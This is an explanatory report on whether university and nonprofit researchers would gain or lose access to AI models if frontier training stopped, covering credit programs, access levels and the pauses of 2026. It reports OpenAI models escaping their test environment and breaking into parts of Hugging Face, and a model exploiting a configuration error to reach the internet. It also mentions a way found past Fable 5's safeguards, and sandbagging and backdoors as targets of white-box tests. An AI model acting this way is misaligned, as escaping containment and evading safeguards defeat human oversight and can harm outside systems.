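# Academic and nonprofit access to AI models if frontier training stopped

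## What would a frozen frontier stop, and who are the outside researchers?

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached, and it would be frozen if no one trained a more capable model. In 2026 a few companies hold it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Researchers at universities and nonprofits also study these companies' models, mostly on terms the companies set. If the companies stopped training better models, those researchers might catch up with company staff, or they might lose the access they have. No one has yet tried a full stop, so any claim about one is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from current access programs, trends in capability and price, and several partial pauses in 2026.

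A developer makes a model by training it. In the first stage, pretraining, software has the model predict the next piece of an enormous body of text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each guess. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes weights as the settings that make up a model's digital "brain", and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Later stages are called post-training. One of them is reinforcement learning (RL), in which software scores the model's attempts at tasks and shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines as processing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of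 arithmetic.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's own apps, its partners, or an API, a paid interface that takes requests from a user's software and returns the model's answers. Researchers who work this way usually have black-box access, meaning they can see only what goes in and what comes out. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has weights that anyone can download. This allows white-box access, meaning researchers can inspect the model's inner workings. Structured access is controlled use on the developer's terms without a copy of the weights, and it ranges from an API to much deeper access.

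### What "pause" can mean

People who argue about a pause often confuse a training stop, a release stop and a ban on research. Under a training stop, developers stop making more capable models, but everyone may keep using existing ones, and a company may still release a finished model that it had held back. Under a release stop, a company keeps new models off general sale while its own staff, and perhaps chosen partners, use them and train their successors. A training stop would presumably help outsiders catch up, because developers would stop advancing the frontier, while a release stop alone would put them further behind with each model that a company finishes in private.

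A research ban would target the search for better methods. The case for it rests mostly on how quickly such methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, that combines a training stop with a research ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend held, capping the size of training runs while leaving research free would slow the frontier but not freeze it. After two years, a run at the cap would produce what had once taken nine times as much compute, and after a little over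 four years, a hundred times as much.

Scher and colleagues want a narrow ban that leaves room for self-driving cars and other single-purpose systems, but it would still affect universities. They guess that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, and they would check compliance partly by interviewing those people and through whistleblower programs. Some academic groups study the training methods in question, and they could lose that research even if they kept every model they use today.

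Whether anyone may still train smaller models depends on where governments set the limit. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the monitored runs. The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120b roughly 5 × 10²⁴. No one could train a new model at that scale, which would make it harder for trailing developers to catch up. The draft treaty would also move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into a monitored facility, and that could include a well-equipped university department's machines.

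Other plans are far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a threshold, and their outright bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. All four would count as a halt, but the loosest would let a university or a second-rank company train a model with a thousand times as much compute as the strictest would.

Developers could also base a freeze on a metric other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least some months. They think it would help, though less than other measures.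 Pachocki concedes that such a limit misses advances made outside pretraining, so RL could keep raising capability while the limit held. A company could also write its own definition, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends that option for a company acting alone. The company's pause might cover only frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well, while staff move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

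All these versions leave inference running, on the condition that existing models are not too dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) would permit inference on existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". If dangerous ones existed, governments would have to watch for forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research itself, or verify that chips ran only approved models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise treats restrictions on training as less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous system. The condition looks less secure than it did in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A freeze that began after such models existed might well bring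 rules on their use, and those rules would probably affect researchers who probe models for dangerous abilities among the first.

### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the safeguards worked.

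Right after the accident, OpenAI had also restricted its own researchers' use of its models. It halted inference on its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let jobs resume one by one, and for Astra it prioritized safety and alignment work.

A second pause came in the autumn and, like the first, concerned models in development. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced the restart in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which distinguished these research settings from the ones in which customers use released models.

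In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model.

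Everything already on sale stayed available. Rojas lists five current Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, that customers could still use through the API in early December.

Press coverage blurred the distinction between the training delay and the release stop. The headline of Nolan's article refers to Anthropic pausing a release, but the text describes postponed training, as does ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The difference is large for outside researchers because a release stop can withhold a model that already exists, while the training delay postpones one that doesn't.

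The pretraining delay fell short of a frozen frontier, because research continued and so did most of the progress. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit where Lifland works. It estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Both judgments can be right, since six weeks may set a company back considerably in a commercial race and still barely change when a given capability arrives.

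In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

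The dispute affects how much the year's events reveal about access. The companies involved expected to resume within weeks or months. A company that expects to resume soon has a commercial reason to maintain its relationships with customers and evaluators, and that reason may weaken if it has no new model on the way.

### Outside researchers and what they use models for

An outside researcher is not employed by the company that made the model, and usually works at a university, a nonprofit or an independent group. University groups include doctoral students and need to publish results that others can check. Nonprofit evaluators include METR, in Berkeley, which tests what models can do and examines how companies handle the risks. Other outside researchers work alone or hold fellowships, some of which AI companies pay for.

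Outside researchers have very different levels of access to frontier AI companies and their models. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, ABC News reports, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators embedded at Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. Accenture is a commercial consultancy, so its staff are not outside researchers in the sense used here, though they do similar work. A doctoral student with an API key and a small grant of credits has no such access. A freeze could easily help the student and hurt METR, or the reverse.

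What a researcher wants the model for also matters. Some researchers study the model itself, for example by testing whether it deceives its users or tracing how it arrives at an answer. Amodei is describing this use when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI and how it goes wrong. Slowing down in 2023 made little sense to him because models then were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right about today's models, a freeze would leave plenty to investigate. These researchers need the model to stay available, and often need access to its internals.

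At other times the model is a research tool that writes code, runs experiments or searches the literature, whether the subject is biology, economics or AI. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work". Researchers who use a model this way may never need its weights. They care more about price, speed and ability, and a freeze would limit ability. Scher and colleagues describe the same limit when they discuss handing alignment research over to AI. They note that early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems, and that more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. In some work the model is both the tool and the subject. For example, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, which also showed what those models could break through.

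Whether outside researchers would gain or lose if frontier training stopped also depends on the baseline. A university group that kept exactly its present API access through a two-year freeze would be no better or worse off than it is today. It would gain relative to AI company staff, who would otherwise have moved on to stronger models in private. It would lose relative to a world where training continued, because it would miss whatever better models would have gone on sale in those two years.

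## What access do academics and nonprofits have now?

Most academics and nonprofit researchers pay to use the best closed models, like any other customer. Some get free credits or a free subscription, and a few hundred have held fellowships with a mentor at an AI company. Hardly any can retrain a closed frontier model or examine its internals.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which the developer controls who may use an AI system, for what purpose, and whether they can modify it. Shevlane compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Developers control modification because a user who could retrain the model could remove its safety features. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, since approved users could reach it only through a website and an API.

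Structured access lets the developer withdraw a capability that later proves unsafe, which is much harder once people have downloaded the software. The same control is a weakness for researchers, who can use the model only as long as the company chooses to provide it. Shevlane pointed out that companies need not make these decisions alone, since governments could regulate the decisions or other bodies could take them over.

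By 2026 that had mostly not happened. In May, RUSI, a British security think tank, held an event where about 40 experts discussed what access outside evaluators and researchers should have. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared working definition of access.

### Paid use and free credits

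The lowest level of access is the ordinary paid API. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can open an account and send requests to Claude without asking the company first.

Free credits make this access cheaper but don't give researchers deeper access to the models. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants normally get $1,000 in API credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. The credits cover only its standard models. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not reply to rejected applicants.

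Recipients are not exempt from the usage policy, even if their research consists of trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's enforcement team acts on any account whose rate of violations passes a threshold. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption through an internal process. People who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, can also apply to a separate program that pays for finding them.

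Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for any of its publicly available models. It reviews applications every three months and especially wants to support researchers with limited money. Researchers must follow OpenAI's usage policies, but they can appeal if it suspends their account. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, nonprofits are eligible if they do research, and recipients who use up their credits must apply again because OpenAI does not top up or extend awards.

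Some of the research OpenAI invites is hard to do with the API access its credits buy. On its grants page, OpenAI asks for proposals on how models work "mechanistically", but an ordinary API shows almost nothing of a model's internal workings. The topics listed in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* include economic effects and human-AI interaction, but not how models work mechanistically.

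Google's nearest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program. In *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, Google offers faculty, staff and PhD students an unstated amount of API credits and higher limits on how many requests they can send in a given time. Applicants must belong to an academic institution or academic research organization, which probably rules out a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. Google reviews applications monthly and may remove access at its discretion. Under 2024 terms, a Google program open to nonprofit research institutions also gave PhD students up to $1,000 in credits for Google's cloud computing service.

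These programs are still running. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, checked Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs on September 19 and found that each was either taking applications or between regular rounds. Google was inviting applications to its academic program in October.

The terms would let the companies continue these programs if frontier training stopped, but don't require them to. OpenAI's credits expire after a year, so a researcher who wanted support throughout a two-year freeze would have to win a second award. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict credits to public models, so participants would presumably still have no access to a model that either company held back.

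### Free accounts for scientists

In the summer of 2026, both companies began giving scientists many more subscriptions. The subscriptions mostly help people who use a model as a research tool. In July, OpenAI promised free accounts to 10,000 researchers at first and 100,000 through 2027 in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Participants would get OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and could each invite four collaborators, who would count toward the total.

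The offer to each new recipient has since become smaller. Under the November terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an approved researcher gets three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for the researcher and two for collaborators. People with earlier awards keep their original terms. Only faculty and postdoctoral researchers can apply, which excludes doctoral students and people at nonprofits who have no academic affiliation. Applications open in rounds, most recently on November 23. OpenAI's listed fields are all in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science, so an economist probably wouldn't qualify.

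Anthropic announced 10,000 seats of its own on August 27. Standard seats are free for a year, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to research groups at academic and nonprofit institutions, and the head of a group can sign up and invite the other members. A group that needs more can apply to the company's AI for Science program for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Biologists and chemists are limited to the Opus models because the Fable models block professional biology requests.

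Excluding fellowships, Anthropic offers far more to scientists who use its models than to outsiders who study the models' safety. The largest science award is 50 times the usual safety award.

Recipients of access awards cannot always use them. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, used AI models to help code the public terms of ten access programs in two separate passes. Nine of the ten programs stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven did not report whether recipients used their access or what came of it. In eight or nine programs, depending on the pass, the terms did not make clear whether recipients could begin their intended work without further approval from their institution. That count is unreliable because the two passes classified only five of the ten programs the same way.

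Lavinda also described a delay from personal experience. After Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research group, university policy required a review, as it did even for free AI tools. In the 18 days after the request, the university sent only an automated ticket, and it still had not replied when the paper appeared. A single case cannot show how common such delays are, but a training stop would not speed up university approvals, so this obstacle would probably remain.

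### Fellowships

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, which began on September 14, 2026 and runs until February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and the company expects each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They get no access to internal systems, so they may see no more of the model than someone with $1,000 in credits.

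Anthropic runs a larger program that also combines funding with mentoring. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The program lets outsiders do safety research, but Anthropic largely sets the agenda, and fellows work on questions that it ranks among its highest priorities.

### Fine-tuning and inspection of internals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on data the researcher chooses. Anthropic does not offer it through its own API. Amazon offers a preview through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, but Anthropic's research credits do not cover it.

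*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for deeper access. It mainly concerns evaluators who test a model before release, so each level also specifies how much information the company shares and how much time the evaluators have. It matches the levels to a European Union code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

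Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access that goes beyond what customers get. Evaluators can query a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch off the safeguard classifiers, read the model's written reasoning, and test copies saved at different points in training. This helps them judge whether a model failed at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. But they will probably find only obvious weaknesses, because prompting can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

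A university group with an ordinary API key falls short of AL1. It tests the product with safeguards on, which can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and rate limits may keep it from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

AL2, or grey-box access, adds a limited view of the model's internals. Evaluators can see how the safeguard classifiers respond and view log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). They can also adjust how the software chooses the next token and fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

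Log-probabilities greatly reduce the sampling needed to measure rare behaviors. Suppose a model gives one exact dangerous answer with probability *p*. If a researcher can only count answers, the estimate of *p* after *n* tries has a relative standard error of √((1 − *p*)/(*pn*)). If *p* is one in a thousand, reducing that error to 10% takes about 100,000 tries. With log-probabilities for each token in the answer, the researcher can add them up to get log *p* and calculate *p* directly.

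AL3 is white-box access. It covers activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it handles a request) and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's performance). Evaluators can also fine-tune the model toward goals they define. They can alter the model's internal state and see how its behavior changes, or look for internal signs that it is lying or deliberately underperforming on a test. White-box methods also make it easier to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Black-box tests can easily miss them.

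Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the companies, since evaluators could use most of these functions through an API while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Companies have some reason for caution, because an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a leaked record of how someone got past the safeguards could help an attacker.

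According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access to closed models as of January 2026, and the evidence for its value came from open-weight models. Anthropic has since embedded a few evaluators with employee-like access, but only selected organizations get this access, and academics cannot apply for it.

### What researchers said they needed

Some research needs very little of this. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, an Oxford study, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 AI researchers. They started with papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller groups, added papers that cited those, and recorded how each team got its models and used them.

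Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used only models that the researchers had internal access to. Only one of the 18 academic papers did. Ten of the academic papers used open-source models, five used an API and two used a mixture.

The kind of access researchers used depended as much on their subject as on their employer. None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, relied on an API alone. Six other papers did, and five of those were evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves.

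The sample leans toward industry because of where the search began, and it includes only finished projects. The interviews provide some evidence about the others. Seven researchers, all based mainly in academia, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models behave after fine-tuning but could not do so without a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model. Another said that ChatGPT could easily keep track of words that a user had replaced with *x* and *y*, but the large open models of the time struggled. For interpretability research, this researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task.

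Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. One author attributed a model's behavior to a training method and learned after publication that the developer hadn't used that method.

People who ran evaluations were better off because they could do much of their work by sending prompts and studying the answers. But a PhD student said that experiments became expensive without free credits, especially when the results had to be statistically significant.

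Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would give trusted researchers fine-tuning, output probabilities, stable versions, more information about each model, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. The credit programs of 2026 are more modest and mostly make the commercial API cheaper.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They used desk research and interviews, mostly in March and April 2024. Four of the six companies subsidized API use for researchers. But the companies decided whom to admit, so they could favor work that suited their own priorities or posed no commercial threat. Midjourney closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image generator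 reproduced copyrighted material, and gave them no refund.

Harrington and Vermeulen also found that government support for researchers depended on the same companies. The US National Science Foundation runs a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and API credits, many of them donated by industry. OpenAI had contributed $1.25 million in credits and Microsoft $20 million in computing. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to decide who gets access.

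Some of this has changed since 2024. Google, which was not among the four companies offering subsidized access that year, now has its academic program, and the free accounts for scientists are new. Developers shared nothing in 2024 about how people used their models, but OpenAI now publishes selected figures, such as its estimate that 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluators have recently had more time and been able to read models' reasoning.

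However, companies still choose the recipients, and safety researchers on the credit programs must still follow the usage policies. Relying on prompts alone also looks riskier than it did in 2023. Bucknall and Trager had already warned that prompting might not be enough to evaluate future models, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors.

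*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what AI company employees can use and what outside safety researchers can. The gap exists partly because employees use newer models and partly because they can do more with any given model. Even if a training stop kept employees from moving on to newer models, it would not by itself let outsiders fine-tune models, use versions without refusals or inspect the internals.

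The following table sets out what each kind of research needs and what outside researchers could usually get in late 2026.

| Kind of research | Access it needs | Access usually granted |
|---|---|---|
| Science with a model as a tool | A capable model and generous usage limits | Paid accounts; free seats for some scientists; up to $50,000 in Anthropic credits per project |
| Behavior of a released model | Many automated queries, sometimes fine-tuning | Paid API or about $1,000 in credits, under the usage policy |
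| Dangerous capabilities | At least AL1: no trained refusals, classifiers off, visible reasoning | AL1 or something close to it, for a few evaluators that the company selects |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | Output probabilities and fine-tuning (AL2) | Partial, and different at each company |
| Methods for aligning models | Fine-tuning, often across a family of related models | Limited fine-tuning of some closed models; full control only of open-weight models |
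| Interpretability | Reading and changing internals (AL3) | Open-weight models only, apart from rare special arrangements |
| Effects on society | Data on usage and training | Figures that the company chooses to publish |

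## Could outside researchers lose a model they already use?

Companies usually withdraw a closed model because they have released a better one. A training stop would remove that reason once companies had released any finished models they were holding back. But a government can restrict a model at any time, and a company can block particular kinds of work on it. Both happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release.

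### The commercial case for continuity

A company spends heavily on a frontier model before it earns anything, and it recovers the money only while customers still want that model. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated revenue and costs for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. They had no accounts for GPT-5 alone, so they counted all of OpenAI's products over those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

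OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5, so the model probably didn't pay for itself. Competition shortened its commercial life, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues note that a company could in theory recover its costs by running a model for longer. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months. If every company stopped training, no better model would displace the best existing ones, and their owners could keep selling them for as long as the freeze lasted. If only one company stopped, its customers could leave for rivals' newer models.

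Anthropic has a further reason to keep selling access to its models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which examines the company's prospectus for a stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. It has also signed compute deals worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel about 70% of them. Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether it uses it or not, so if training stopped, it would presumably want paying customers to use it.

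The same contracts could endanger Anthropic if a freeze slowed sales. Better models have presumably driven much of its growth so far. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of the commitments, which is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover these commitments, and that demand may already be nearing saturation. A company short of money would probably keep its paid API running, but it could easily cut free accounts and research credits, which bring in little or no revenue.

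Training and inference also use the same chips. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects that if Anthropic runs short of computing capacity, it will have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more at a time when it is scarcer and possibly more expensive. A training stop should ease such a shortage. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that inference uses about 40% of OpenAI's compute, so a stop could free much of the rest. It would free less if the company continued small-scale research, as Anthropic did during its autumn delay.

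### What happens to older models

A company has the strongest commercial reason to keep offering its best model, and less reason to keep offering weaker ones. Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes the retirements to the cost and complexity of serving models, which grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

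The dates fit this explanation. Anthropic appears to guarantee that each new model will stay available for a year after launch. If so, four of the six dates on which it announced retirements in 2026 fell within two days of a launch. In September, for example, it announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement two days after launching Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic would have less reason to retire models if it had no new ones to make room for. It could still save money by serving fewer than the 16 it had active in early December. Fable 5.2, released in November, looks safest. A researcher who needs Opus 4.6 for a comparison is more likely to lose access, because Anthropic could move that model's customers to a newer one without losing much revenue.

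Anthropic also does not guarantee any model past November 9, 2027, the date on its schedule for Fable 5.2, so a two-year freeze that began in December 2026 would outlast every guarantee. But these dates are minimums, and a model can remain available after its date passes. The guarantee for Haiku 4.5 ran out in October, and by early December Anthropic had not announced the model's retirement.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its launch. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the six-month promise may not cover every well-known model. Some developers can buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. They have to arrange this with the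 sales team, and $1,000 in research credits would probably cover little of the price.

Companies can also remove functions that researchers need while still selling the model. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages since May 2026. New customers lost it first, and from January 6, 2027, even active existing customers won't be able to start new jobs. They can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying models. In October, Anthropic removed from the latest version of its API the settings that control how randomly Claude chooses its next token, which researchers use to make answers more consistent or more varied. A freeze wouldn't prevent changes like these, since a company can make them without releasing a new model.

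Anthropic committed in 2025 to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Outsiders can't use a stored model, but Anthropic hopes to make past models public again and has been exploring ways to keep selected ones available after retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full retirement process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), Anthropic again cited cost and complexity as obstacles to public access. A freeze on frontier training could free chips for running old models, although the commitments don't require Anthropic to use them that way.

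In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing code. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and describes this as an underestimate. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks and which researchers could not use to check results obtained with Codex.

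After complaints, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available to researchers who applied through a form, but OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021, so OpenAI lost no sales by dropping it. In a freeze, a model that researchers value but few customers pay for might be at just as much risk of being dropped.

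### The Fable 5 suspension

A government can order a company to withdraw a model even if it sells well. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected partners. On June 12, the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) specifies that this included the company's own foreign employees.

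Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, from what had been its top public tier until that week. Researchers lost the best Claude model but could still use a weaker one.

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models had the same abilities, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing earlier that month, so it had a strong financial reason to restore access quickly, but couldn't do so without the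 government's agreement.

On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 began returning to users the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before it became unavailable for nearly three weeks.

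This was the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The firm warns that such controls can cover indirect use, such as a foreign employee using a program that sends requests to the model through an API. It advises companies to identify which of their staff and software could reach a restricted model, in case the government restricts others.

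University groups often include foreign students and staff, and many share accounts or software. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, they could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. American researchers would be better off than they were in June. Their foreign colleagues might wait longer to regain access, because a company still serving its American customers would lose less money and might push less hard for a settlement.

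A freeze could make such orders more likely. Governments would probably impose a freeze because they considered frontier models dangerous, and they might then scrutinize the most capable models already on sale. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process could give researchers more warning than they had in June, but it wouldn't guarantee that they kept access to the model.

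### Why safeguards block harmless work

Some researchers couldn't use Fable 5 for their work even when it was commercially available, because its safeguard classifiers blocked their requests. A classifier often can't detect a user's intent from the text. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to fix them or attack the people who run it.

Anthropic has its classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as clearly dangerous ones. It also adds a safety margin, so that they block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. It also limits the damage from a minor failure, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier may still reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than at any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate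 users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

If dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Even a small error rate can therefore be a nuisance to legitimate users.

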